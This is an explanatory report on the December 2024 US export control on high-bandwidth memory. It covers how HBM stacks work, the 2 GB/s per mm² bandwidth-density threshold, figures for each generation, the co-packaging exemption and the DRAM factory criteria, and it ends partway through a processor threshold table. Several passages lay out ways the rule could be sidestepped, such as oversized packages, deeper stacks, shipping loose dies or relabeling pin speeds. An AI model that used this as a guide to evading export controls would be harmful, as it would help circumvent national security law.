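# Design of the December 2024 US export control on high-bandwidth memory

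## High-bandwidth memory and the earlier chip controls

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed directly beside a processor so that the processor can access data very quickly. Almost every chip that trains or runs large AI models uses it. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use goods, began to require a license for sending HBM to China. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created the requirement as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The requirement also covers Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and it applies to memory made in South Korea, whose companies sell most of the world's supply.

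By December 2024, the US had restricted exports of AI chips for two years. Those controls covered finished processors but not high-bandwidth memory, so a Chinese company that could not buy a top American AI chip could still buy the memory for a chip of its own.

### How a stack is built

Ordinary computer memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). It usually sits on separate chips some distance from the processor, connected by a fairly narrow set of wires on the motherboard. HBM is a stack of thin DRAM chips, called dies, linked by through-silicon vias, which are tiny electrical connections that run vertically through the silicon. Another die at the bottom, the base die, connects the stack to the processor. The stack and the processor sit side by side in a single package on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with very fine wiring.

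What this buys is width. Each DRAM die uses only some of the connections in the base die, but the dies work as independent channels, and together they keep all the lines busy, as *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) explains. The bandwidth of a stack, meaning how much data it can move per second, follows from two numbers:

bandwidth (GB/s) = number of data pins × rate per pin (Gb/s) ÷ 8

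An HBM2E stack has 1,024 pins that each run at up to 3.6 gigabits per second. Multiplying these and dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes gives 461 GB/s. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, list a standard DDR5 server memory module at 51 GB/s and an HBM4 stack with the same speed per pin at 1,638 GB/s. The HBM4 stack has more bandwidth because it has 32 times as many pins as the DDR5 module.

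JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, has defined six generations of HBM. The figures below are the maximums Ma and Patterson list for each generation, along with the Nvidia processor they match to it.

| Generation | Year introduced | Rate per pin (Gb/s) | Data pins | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | DRAM dies per stack | Nvidia processor (stacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1.0 | 1,024 | 128 | 4 | none |
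| HBM2 | 2016 | 2.4 | 1,024 | 307 | 8 | V100 (4) |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 3.6 | 1,024 | 461 | 12 | A100 (5) |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 6.4 | 1,024 | 819 | 12 | H100 (5) |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 9.8 | 1,024 | 1,254 | 16 | B100 (8) |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 16 | Rubin R100 (8) |

Up to HBM3E, nearly all the gain in bandwidth came from faster pins. With HBM4, JEDEC doubled the number of pins instead. Manufacturers also switched from a DRAM process to a logic process, the kind used to make processors, for HBM4's base die. That leaves room for extra circuitry, so designers can move the memory controller, or even some computing, into the bottom of the stack. This slightly complicates a rule that depends on distinguishing memory from processors.

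For export control, these numbers matter less than the commercial fact that a stack is a finished product before it is joined to a processor. The memory company makes the stack and sells it as a unit. The two are joined later in a separate packaging step, often at another company's plant and in another country. Grunewald and Akula (2026) note in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, an analysis of gaps in the US controls, that this separation makes it possible to target HBM at all.

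### Why AI processors depend on it

Processors have become faster at arithmetic much more quickly than memory has become faster at feeding them. Between 2012 and 2022, according to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold. Engineers call the result the memory wall. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use a standard model of it:

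achievable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of calculations the program performs on each byte it fetches. When I is small, the second term is lower, so the program runs faster with more bandwidth but not with a faster processor.

Chips running large language models spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A model answers in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which involves a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. In the second, called decode, it generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again and use each one once.

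The weights of LLaMA-3 8B, a small model from Meta, occupy 16 GB, and a processor must read them all to produce each token. A processor with five HBM2E stacks can read 2,305 GB per second, so it can produce at most about 144 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic. With eight HBM4 stacks, the ceiling is about 1,024. Long conversations lower both figures because the processor must also reread the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for everything said so far. At 128,000 tokens, this model's cache reaches 17.2 GB, more than the weights, and the HBM2E processor's ceiling falls to about 69 tokens per second. Operators can serve many users together so that they share each read of the weights, but the processor must still read a separate cache for each user.

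BIS described the bottleneck in similar terms. It wrote that as logic gets faster, memory capacity and bandwidth have to grow with it, or the processor can't reach its full capability. The agency called HBM critical to both training and inference (running a finished model). A training chip with poor memory is still a poor chip, but the engineering literature supports the bandwidth argument more strongly for inference than for training. Prefill, the stage of inference that processes the prompt, is often limited by arithmetic, and Ma and Patterson describe it as similar to training.

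Two US companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to do without HBM by filling very large chips with SRAM, a faster but bulkier memory that sits on the processor. Language models soon became too large for the SRAM, and both companies later had to add external DRAM. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, uses HBM like other AI chip designers.

### Three manufacturers

SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American, account for 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to Grunewald and Akula. SK hynix made the first HBM chip in 2013 with the US processor company AMD and led the market for years, but its lead has shrunk. In the second quarter of 2026 it took 50 percent of HBM revenue, against 33 percent for Samsung and 18 percent for Micron, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (Park, 2026). A year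 earlier SK hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15 percent. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein, using Korean export statistics, estimated that Samsung then overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in HBM sales to SK hynix's $7.6 billion.

China's main DRAM manufacturer, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is well behind the leading HBM producers. In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula placed its HBM production at the second generation, comparable to what Korean companies first made in 2016. But CXMT was reportedly trying to skip a generation and get within three or four years of the leaders.

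High-bandwidth memory is convenient to regulate because only three companies sell it, it accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, and it is scarce. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage, which began in 2025, will last at least until the end of 2027. However, two of the three sellers are foreign, which complicates regulation.

### How US export law works

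The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of civilian goods and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover shipments out of the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between users inside one foreign country.

The controls apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR". These include goods inside the United States, American goods anywhere, and, under foreign direct product (FDP) rules, some goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. Most items subject to the EAR can be sent to most places without a license.

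Whether a license is necessary depends first on what the item is. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The number for advanced processors is 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics, A for hardware and the remaining digits for the particular entry. Lower-case letters mark paragraphs within an entry, so 3A090.a and 3A090.b cover two classes of processor, and the new paragraph 3A090.c covers HBM. Entries describe items by technical measurements. When industry asked in 2022 how BIS defined artificial intelligence for its chip controls, Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler answered that the agency had relied on the parameters of the chip and had not used a definition of AI (Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*).

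Whether an item needs a license also depends on its destination, user and use. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS also maintains an Entity List of companies and institutions that need a license for goods other buyers can get without one. Finally, it restricts certain uses, such as building a supercomputer in China, so an otherwise harmless item can need a license because of what the buyer plans to do with it.

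A seller who needs a license applies to BIS, and the regulations usually state in advance whether the agency is likely to grant it. The applicant should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial and a license under a presumption of approval. BIS reviews some applications case by case, with no stated presumption. License exceptions are standing permissions to ship without applying if the seller meets the listed conditions.

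### What the 2022 and 2023 rules left out

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created ECCN 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Exporting either to China required a license, and most applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS justified the controls by citing China's use of advanced computing for military modernization, weapons design and surveillance.

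The 2022 entry covered a chip only if it could perform 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s. The wording of the data-transfer test shows how little BIS was thinking about memory as a product. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a digest of the new entries by the law firm Arent Fox, gives it as the transfer rate to or from integrated circuits "other than volatile memories". Volatile memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the category includes DRAM and therefore HBM. The test thus excluded the connection between a processor and its HBM, the widest one in the package. An HBM stack on its own could not meet the entry either, because it is not a processor. BIS worded the test this way because it wanted to catch processors that could work together in large numbers, which depends on the links between them.

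The 2022 rule restricted equipment for Chinese factories that could make DRAM at a half-pitch (a measure of how finely a factory can draw its circuits) of 18 nanometers or less. This made it harder for China to make advanced memory, but China could still buy it from Korea as easily as before.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) replaced the entry's old parameters with the simpler paragraphs 3A090.a and 3A090.b. It dropped the test for connection speed because chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI. It kept a test for computing performance, now measured as total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The old threshold is equivalent to a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800. BIS also added a test of performance density, which relates TPP to the area of the chip.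 An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said this test was meant to stop "chiplet workarounds", in which a buyer strings together many small chips to match one large one.

BIS also extended the license requirement to more countries and began to consider where a buyer is headquartered, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the control by ordering through a subsidiary in another country.

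All of these changes concerned processors. By the end of 2023, a Chinese AI company could not readily buy a leading Nvidia chip. It also could not easily have a comparable chip of its own design made abroad, because the 2022 FDP rule covered such chips. But it could have the processor die made in China, order HBM from Korea and package the two together domestically. As long as the buyer was not on the Entity List, 3A090 did not restrict the memory order.

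### What BIS wanted from the new control

BIS described the omission plainly. HBM stacks are an important part of producing advanced AI chips, the agency wrote, and 3A090 had not previously controlled them. Because China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, the new paragraph was meant "to slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production". (PRC is the People's Republic of China.)

That is a narrower aim than the one behind the processor controls. The 2022 and 2023 rules were mainly meant to deny China computing power that others had built, while the HBM control targets the chips China builds for itself. BIS links the control to the same dangers as before, and adds that advanced AI could support offensive cyber operations and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. But the control works by constraining industrial production, since a Chinese designer with a working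 processor cannot ship an AI chip without memory to put beside it.

The premise that Chinese chipmakers depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory looks sound. More than a year after the rule, Grunewald and Akula found that Huawei was still relying mainly on stacks it had stockpiled from Samsung, and to a lesser extent SK hynix, because they were better than anything the Chinese memory maker CXMT could supply. But the control slows Chinese production only if the stockpiles run out before domestic suppliers catch up.

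### A Korean stack and a Chinese buyer

One example illustrates most of the rule's design. A Korean manufacturer offers an HBM2E stack to a chip designer that is headquartered in China and is not on the Entity List. The designer wants the stack delivered to China, where it will package it with its own processor. HBM2E dates from 2019 and was two generations behind the best available memory when BIS wrote the rule, but it was still a generation ahead of what CXMT was making in early 2026. In the summer of 2024, the chip controls did not require a license for this sale.

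Someone who has to classify the same shipment under the December 2024 rule faces a longer job. One commenter had complained of the 2022 rule that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. BIS disagreed at the time, though it conceded in the 2024 rule that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones. For the HBM2E stack, the work comes down to five questions:

1. How much bandwidth does the stack have for its area? Above 2 GB/s per square millimeter, it belongs under ECCN 3A090.c.
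2. Has anyone already joined it to a processor? Here nobody has. If somebody had, the combined chip might belong under a different entry, with different limits.
3. Is it subject to the EAR? The stack comes from a Korean factory and will never pass through the United States, so the answer depends on an FDP rule.
4. Do the destination and the buyer's headquarters create a license requirement, and if so, how will BIS treat the application?
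5. Does a license exception or a temporary license allow the sale without an application?

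## Calculating memory bandwidth density

The Korean manufacturer's HBM2E stack moves 461 GB of data per second and covers about 110 square millimeters. Dividing the bandwidth by the area gives 4.2 GB/s per square millimeter. This exceeds the limit of 2, so the stack falls under ECCN 3A090.c.

Calculating memory bandwidth density from a datasheet takes about a minute, but BIS did not specify some of the inputs. Two early accounts of the rule incorrectly put the limit at 3.3, which would leave HBM2, the generation before HBM2E, uncontrolled. HBM2 also exceeds the actual limit.

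### The formula and its technical note

ECCN 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory with a "memory bandwidth density" greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A technical note in the entry defines the term:

memory bandwidth density (GB/s/mm²) = memory bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack or package (mm²)

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a follow-up rule published six weeks later, kept the same formula and limit.

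Datasheets give pin speeds in gigabits per second, so an exporter who doesn't convert them to gigabytes will overstate the density eightfold. For a stack of 110 mm², the limit is 220 GB/s. A stack with 1,024 data pins reaches that when each pin runs at about 1.7 gigabits per second, and HBM2E pins run at up to 3.6.

The words "up to" matter because memory can run below its rated speed, and the technical note does not specify which speed to use. For processors, BIS requires exporters to calculate performance at the theoretical maximum and assume the highest value the manufacturer claims, but it wrote no such instruction for memory. If a seller relabeled an HBM2E stack as a part that runs at 1.6 gigabits per second per pin, its calculated density would drop to 1.9, just under the limit, but the silicon would be the same and the buyer might be able to run it faster. The cautious course is to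 use the highest speed the stack can reach.

Area means footprint, so a stack's height doesn't affect its bandwidth density. Micron sells HBM3E with either eight or twelve DRAM dies, holding 24 GB or 36 GB. Both versions measure 11 by 11 mm and move more than 1.2 terabytes per second, so they have the same density, at least 9.9 GB/s per mm², despite their different capacities. This is a little odd, because BIS justified the control by saying that AI processors need memory capacity as well as bandwidth, and the formula leaves out capacity.

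If a stack is inside a larger package, the exporter uses the bandwidth of the packaged device and the area of the package. This lowers the calculated density, sometimes by a lot.

JEDEC's standards define what the industry calls HBM, but a manufacturer could make a slightly different memory and call it something else. Under the note, BIS therefore counts any DRAM chip as high-bandwidth memory if its memory bandwidth density exceeds 2, whether or not it follows a JEDEC standard.

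BIS could not rely on generation names because manufacturers' labels do not always match the JEDEC standards. One Micron page lists "HBM2" at up to 410 GB/s, although JEDEC's HBM2 standard stops at 307 GB/s. The larger figure matches the first HBM2E stacks, such as Samsung's Flashbolt, which ran at 3.2 gigabits per second per pin according to AnandTech. A rule that listed controlled generations by name would have led to disputes over whether Micron's product was HBM2 or HBM2E. Under either label, the formula divides 410 GB/s by 110 mm² to give a density of 3.7 GB/s per mm².

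### Why BIS chose density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a limit on memory bandwidth density instead of the bandwidth of each stack. BIS explained that it chose density so that the control would still apply if a chip used a larger number of smaller HBM stacks, which would add little to the cost.

If the control had limited each stack to 300 GB/s, it would have covered HBM2E, but a manufacturer could have evaded it by halving the design to 512 pins on a 55 mm² stack. Each half-stack would move 230 GB/s, and two would fit side by side in the space of the original, giving the processor the same bandwidth. Dividing bandwidth by area prevents this because each half-stack still has a density of 4.2 GB/s per mm². BIS had added performance density to its processor rule in 2023 for the same reason.

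Using density also keeps ordinary memory outside the control. BIS noted that HBM is built for very high bandwidth and general consumer DRAM is not, so it expected the threshold to apply narrowly to HBM. For example, a chip of GDDR7, the current memory for graphics cards, moves 128 GB/s with 32 data pins each running at 32 gigabits per second. A first-generation HBM stack had the same bandwidth, so a limit on bandwidth alone could not separate the two. But the GDDR7 package covers about 168 mm² and the HBM stack covered about 40 mm², which gives densities of 0.8 and 3.2 GB/s per mm².

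Area matters because space beside the processor is limited. *Scaling the Memory Wall*, an article by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that chip designers can usually give HBM only two of the processor's four edges because they need the other two for connections that leave the package. Memory that delivers more bandwidth from the same area is therefore more useful to an AI chip.

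Strictly, though, the limited resource is the length of the processor's edge, not the area beside it. An HBM2E stack with its usual 11 mm side against the processor extends about 10 mm away from it. If a manufacturer made the stack 22 mm deep, it would occupy the same length of edge and deliver the same 461 GB/s, but its density would fall to 1.9 GB/s per mm². The formula would allow this way around the rule, but it would be expensive because the larger base die would waste silicon and the package would need a larger interposer.

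A chip designer can also give up compactness. Eighteen GDDR7 chips, which 3A090.c does not cover, supply about 2,304 GB/s, the same as five HBM2E stacks. They take up about 3,000 mm² instead of 550, and their signals travel farther across a circuit board, which uses more power. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card already carries sixteen GDDR7 chips, so using eighteen is plausible. The control makes it hard to get memory that is both fast and compact, but it does not cap a Chinese processor's total bandwidth.

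### Values for each generation

BIS did not publish the stack areas it used to set its threshold, as The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* noted the day the rule came out. The article assumed that a stack covers 100 to 125 mm² and estimated HBM2E's memory bandwidth density at 3.7 to 4.6 GB/s per mm². Manufacturers' dimensions allow a more precise estimate.

The dimensions for the early generations come from SK hynix, which displayed HBM and HBM2 stacks beside a GDDR5 graphics memory chip at an Nvidia conference in April 2016. *How Small (Or Big) Is HBM2?* (Rabik, 2016) reported that the first-generation HBM stack was the smallest of the three, at about 5.5 by 7.3 mm, and that the HBM2 stack measured about 7.75 by 11.9 mm. ServeTheHome, a site that covers server hardware, reports that SK hynix increased the footprint from 10 by 11 mm with HBM4, but it gives the new size as 12.4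 by 11 mm in one place and 12.8 by 11 mm in another. Micron's HBM3E measures 11 by 11 mm.

The table combines these areas with the bandwidths that Ma and Patterson list. For HBM2, it also includes the original speed of 256 GB/s, which JEDEC later raised to 307. The last column shows the area at which a stack or package's density would drop to exactly 2, where the entry no longer covers it.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s/mm²) | Area at which density is 2 (mm²) |
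|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 128 | 40 | 3.2 | 64 |
| HBM2 | 256–307 | 92 | 2.8–3.3 | 128–154 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 110 | 4.2 | 230 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 110–121 | 6.8–7.4 | 410 |
| HBM3E | 1,254 | 121 | 10.4 | 627 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 136–141 | 14.5–15.0 | 1,024 |
| GDDR7 (one chip) | 128 | 168 | 0.8 | 64 |
| LPDDR5X (one 64-bit package) | 68 | about 170 | 0.4 | 34 |
| DDR5 (one 8-bit chip) | 6.4 | about 90 | 0.07 | 3.2 |

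Phones and laptops use LPDDR5X memory, while PCs and servers ordinarily use DDR5. Package sizes vary by product, but not enough to bring either type up to the limit. A DDR5 chip would have to be nearly 30 times smaller to reach it.

Every generation of HBM, including the first, exceeds the threshold. BIS likewise wrote in December 2024 that all HBM stacks then in production exceeded it. HBM2 doubled the bandwidth of a stack but more than doubled its area, so at its original speed its density was slightly lower than that of first-generation HBM. Density rose sharply only with HBM2E, when pins became much faster and stack area grew little.

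The limit captures HBM2E and every later generation because BIS set it in the wide gap between ordinary memory, with a density below 1, and the weakest HBM, at 2.8, rather than between HBM2 and HBM2E. HBM2E has more than twice the density the limit allows, and each later generation exceeds it further. No reasonable disagreement about measurements would bring HBM2E under the limit. Even if the Korean stack measured 125 mm², the largest area The Next Platform considered, and ran at only the 3.2 gigabits per pin of the first HBM2E parts, its density would still be 3.3.

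BIS created a license exception for some sales of 3A090.c memory, and only stacks below 3.3 can qualify. The Next Platform mistook this figure for the limit of the whole control and concluded that HBM2 "would make the cut". *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, relied on that estimate and described 3.3 as the point where the countrywide restriction begins. Government officials told CSIS that they intended HBM2 sales to China to continue under strict checks on the buyer and the use. But HBM2 is still a controlled item that may qualify for an exception. An exporter who believed it was outside 3A090.c could break the law by shipping it without a license or an exception.

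The exporter also can't assume that HBM2 is below 3.3 GB/s per mm². The Next Platform estimated 3.1 using an area of 100 mm², but at 92 mm² the fastest HBM2 reaches 3.34.

BIS probably set the threshold as low as 2 for the reason it gave, to separate HBM from other DRAM. The number fits poorly with a common account of the controls, given by Grunewald and Akula, that they aim to cut China off from HBM more advanced than it can make. CXMT makes second-generation HBM, so a threshold that matched this aim would sit above HBM2, but the entry covers memory that China already produces. Later parts of the rule, the license policy and the exception, set out which HBM was tolerable.

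### What could end up on the other side

HBM has a much higher memory bandwidth density than ordinary memory, but a product's density can be lowered, most simply by using a bigger package. The calculation for a packaged stack uses the area of the package, so a single HBM2E stack in a package 16 mm on a side has a density of 1.8 GB/s per mm² and is no longer covered. An HBM3E stack would need a package slightly more than 25 mm on a side. An HBM4 stack would need one 32 mm on a side, which is large for one memory stack but not for a chip package. Adding more stacks does not by itself help the seller, because the calculation uses the bandwidth of the whole device. A package with four HBM2E stacks would need an area of about 922 mm² to fall outside the control.

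An HBM stack has thousands of tiny contacts that match the fine wiring of an interposer, while an ordinary package has far fewer and coarser ones. A designer who received HBM2E in an oversized package would therefore probably have to remove the stack before placing it beside a processor. Using the larger area in the formula makes sense for a legitimate finished product, whose user has to find room for the whole package. It makes much less sense if someone plans to discard the package, but BIS wrote no exclusion for empty space.

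Under the note, the entry still covers a stack that is permanently attached to a small logic chip if that chip serves only as a control interface and contains the physical layer, the circuitry that sends and receives the electrical signals. A separate exemption applies to HBM packaged with a chip whose main job is processing.

The bandwidth density of ordinary DRAM could also rise, and GDDR7 is the closest to the threshold of 2. JEDEC's standard allows GDDR7 to reach 192 GB/s per chip, which would bring its density to 1.1 in the same package. Exceeding the threshold would require each of its 32 pins to run at more than 84 gigabits per second, so graphics memory will stay below it for some time.

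GDDR7 is safely below the threshold only because the calculation uses its 168 mm² package, which is much larger than the die inside. A GDDR7 die that holds 16 gigabits and moves 128 GB/s would exceed a density of 2 GB/s per square millimeter if it measured less than 64 mm², which means storing more than 0.25 gigabits per square millimeter. SemiAnalysis gives a figure of 0.296 for a DDR4 die from SK hynix. Graphics memory is usually less dense than DDR4, so a particular die might fall above or below the threshold. The note specifies which area to use for a stack and for a package, but not for a single bare die. If BIS used the die's own area, unpackaged graphics memory could count as HBM. BIS is unlikely to have intended this, since it wanted to leave consumer DRAM alone.

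For HBM itself, the missing category has the opposite effect. A loose DRAM die fits the entry less well than a finished stack, and a manufacturer could ship loose dies to China for another company to stack. Micron lists eight channels for HBM2. An HBM2E die that supplied two of its stack's eight channels would move about 115 GB/s from an area of roughly 110 mm², a density of about 1 GB/s per mm². The buyer would still have to stack and connect the dies, which is difficult, and BIS requires a license to send China the technology for producing 3A090.c memory.

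New kinds of stacked memory for phones and laptops come closer to exceeding the control threshold. Manufacturers want to give mobile processors more bandwidth for running AI models on the device, and one way is to use many slow pins, as HBM does. For example, a mobile memory with 512 pins running at 3.2 gigabits per second each would move 205 GB/s. As a bare stack of 80 mm², it would have a density of 2.6 GB/s/mm² and need a license for China. In a package of 120 mm², its density would be 1.7 GB/s/mm² and it would not need a license under this entry. When BIS explained a temporary license, it acknowledged that memory covered by 3A090.c might go into consumer electronics that raise no concern about advanced AI.

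The control may not cover high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash chips in much the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson recommend research on this kind of memory, which would provide similar bandwidth with about ten times the capacity. In a footprint like HBM's, its memory bandwidth density would be far above 2. But the technical note extends the term "high bandwidth memory" only to DRAM chips, and flash is not DRAM. The word "includes" in the note leaves BIS some room to argue that the list is not complete, but the more natural reading excludes flash because BIS's explanation of the entry describes HBM throughout as a kind of DRAM. A company with a borderline product can ask BIS for an advisory opinion before it ships.

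### The separate test for DRAM factories

BIS classifies a stack by its *memory bandwidth density*, the amount of data it can move per second per square millimeter. The December 2024 rule also uses a similarly named measure, *memory density*, to decide whether a DRAM factory is advanced. Memory density is the amount of data a chip can hold per square millimeter.

Under the factory test, exporters may need a license to send equipment, materials or other goods to a Chinese plant that makes "advanced-node integrated circuits", and BIS also restricts what Americans may do to support such production. A company that sells etching machines to CXMT therefore has to know whether CXMT's DRAM is in this class, but a Korean manufacturer selling a finished HBM2E stack does not.

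Until December 2024, DRAM counted as advanced under the 2022 rule if its half-pitch was 18 nanometers or less. BIS saw that a factory could get around this test by rearranging the cells that store each bit to fit more memory into the same area, or by stacking the chips, because neither would change the half-pitch. The test also did not capture HBM. BIS therefore replaced it with two direct measurements, then revised them in January 2025 and added a count of through-silicon vias. A chip counts as advanced if it meets any one of the criteria in force.

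| Criterion | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a memory cell | below 0.0019 µm² | below 0.0026 µm² |
| Memory density | above 0.288 Gb/mm² | above 0.20 Gb/mm² |
| Through-silicon vias per die | no criterion | more than 3,000 |

The December numbers came from an industry roadmap. It describes DRAM with an 18-nanometer half-pitch as having a cell area of 0.00194 µm² and a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. The cell area follows from a standard DRAM layout, in which a cell takes up six times the square of the half-pitch:

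6 × (0.018 µm)² = 0.00194 µm²

BIS rounded the roadmap's cell size down to 0.0019 and required cells to be smaller than that. Its second criterion was a density greater than 0.288. A chip that exactly matched the roadmap's description of 18-nanometer DRAM therefore met neither criterion, although the old test had expressly covered it.

A larger problem was that the roadmap described a theoretical chip. BIS examined more production data and found that real 18-nanometer-class DRAM has larger cells and stores less per square millimeter than the model predicts. Figures from SemiAnalysis support this finding. The DDR4 die with a density of 0.296 is only slightly above 0.288, even though it comes from SK hynix's D1z process, which is finer than the 18-nanometer class. A typical chip from an older process in that class would have fallen below 0.288.

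BIS therefore raised the limit on cell area and lowered the one on density, both of which bring in more factories. The agency presented the changes as a clarification of its original intent, but acknowledged that they extended controls to DRAM plants the December definition had not covered. Exporters had to comply with the December version from December 31, 2024, and with its replacement from January 31, 2025, so the narrower test applied for only a month.

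BIS also mixed up units in the December rule. It set the density limit at 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter, but in a note under the definition it instructed exporters to measure the chip's capacity in gigabytes, and it repeated the error in its explanation of the rule. A gigabyte is eight gigabits. An HBM2E stack that holds 16 GB in 110 mm² has a density of 1.16 gigabits per square millimeter, four times the limit, but an exporter who followed the note would get 0.145, well below it. Micron's 24 GB HBM3E stack would come out at 0.198, and only its 36 GB version, at 0.298, would exceed the limit. The test, which BIS had rewritten partly to capture HBM, would therefore have missed nearly all of it. In January BIS changed "gigabytes" to "gigabits".

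The January version also settled which area to use for a single die, which is the die's own area. The December note had covered only packages and stacks. The change matters for HBM because the density of one die is low. The vias take up room that could otherwise hold memory cells, and SemiAnalysis puts SK hynix's HBM3 at 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter, about half the density of the DDR4 die. That is under both the December and the January limits, but a stack of eight such dies totals 1.28, far over both. A factory that makes the dies and leaves the stacking to another company could have argued that its own product was not advanced.

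The number of through-silicon vias distinguishes HBM from ordinary DRAM, since HBM needs thousands and ordinary DRAM has few or none. ServeTheHome reports more than 20,000 for SK hynix's HBM4. A plant that makes HBM dies can therefore count as advanced under this criterion, even if its memory cells are large and its dies store little.

At the same time, BIS made more equipment sales depend on the definition. In December it had extended US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment bought by any of 16 companies with a special designation on the Entity List. The January rule applied the same provision to equipment for any plant in China that makes advanced logic chips or DRAM, whether or not BIS has listed its owner. CXMT was not on the Entity List, so whether US law applied to a foreign toolmaker's sale to the company could now depend on the cell area and density of CXMT's memory.

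## When memory joined to a processor is exempt

A Korean manufacturer's HBM2E stack falls under ECCN 3A090.c only while it is a separate product. If someone joins it to a processor before it goes to China, the package is usually covered by the rules for processors instead. Those rules depend on computing power, not memory, so a package with plenty of HBM and a weak processor may not need a license under 3A090.

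### What the exclusion covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the exclusion in the technical note to 3A090.c. The entry does not cover a package with both HBM and a logic chip "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". It still covers HBM attached to a logic chip that serves only as its control interface. Without the dominant-function condition, any seller of bare HBM could have tried to claim the exclusion because the base die is a logic chip.

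BIS did not define "dominant function" or "processing" in the note. Cost would be a poor measure of dominance, because HBM makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip. Silicon area would be a worse measure, because it would make Nvidia's H100 a memory product, which BIS plainly did not intend. The H100 has a processor die of 814 mm² and five stacks of HBM, each with eight DRAM dies of roughly 110 mm². The memory dies total about 4,400 mm², more than five times the area of the processor.

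The sensible reading is to classify the package by what it does as a unit. A memory device returns the same data that was stored in it, while a processor returns results calculated from data. On this reading, an AI chip is a processor no matter how much HBM is packaged with it.

Some products are harder to classify, such as the Broadcom router chips that use HBM in the package to hold data waiting to be forwarded. These chips inspect and direct data but do little calculation on it. An exporter would still have a good argument that this counts as processing, because otherwise the router chip would have to be classified as memory.

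### Why BIS relied on the rules for finished products

BIS said it was concerned about HBM exported as a stand-alone product. When the memory is already built into another product, the agency considered the controls on that product sufficient. This follows from the rule's aim of slowing China's own chip production, since a foreign chip with its memory already attached is no use to a Chinese designer who needs separate stacks. A foreign chip powerful enough to worry BIS needs a license anyway.

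For the same reason, BIS added no ".z" control for products that contain HBM. Several entries on the Commerce Control List have a paragraph ending in .z, which covers computers, network equipment and other goods that contain an advanced processor. Without these paragraphs, a buyer could avoid the chip controls by ordering a whole server. BIS specified that the HBM limit does not affect whether a product falls under a .z paragraph. Otherwise, network equipment could have needed a license just because one of its chips had HBM in the package.

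The license exception Notified Advanced Computing allows exporters to send some less powerful AI chips to China after notifying BIS. Exporters cannot use it for bare HBM, because BIS feared that buyers would divert the memory into chips for training advanced AI. They can use it for a processor that contains HBM, as long as the processor qualifies.

The exemption works well if the processor is the valuable part of the package, or at least if its computing power is a fair guide to the package's value. That is true of most leading AI chips. BIS did not discuss products in which the memory is worth much more than the processor.

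### Classifying a stack, an AI processor and a gaming chip

The exclusion works differently for a bare stack, a powerful processor and a weak one. The only logic chip in the Korean HBM2E stack is its base die, which only connects and controls the memory, so the stack stays in 3A090.c. The Chinese designer's plan to package it with a processor later doesn't change this, because the exporter classifies the product in the form in which it ships.

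Nvidia's H200 is an AI processor with six stacks of HBM3E. Its dominant function is processing, so it is outside 3A090.c, and the exporter turns to the limits for processors:

| Paragraph | Total processing performance (TPP) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

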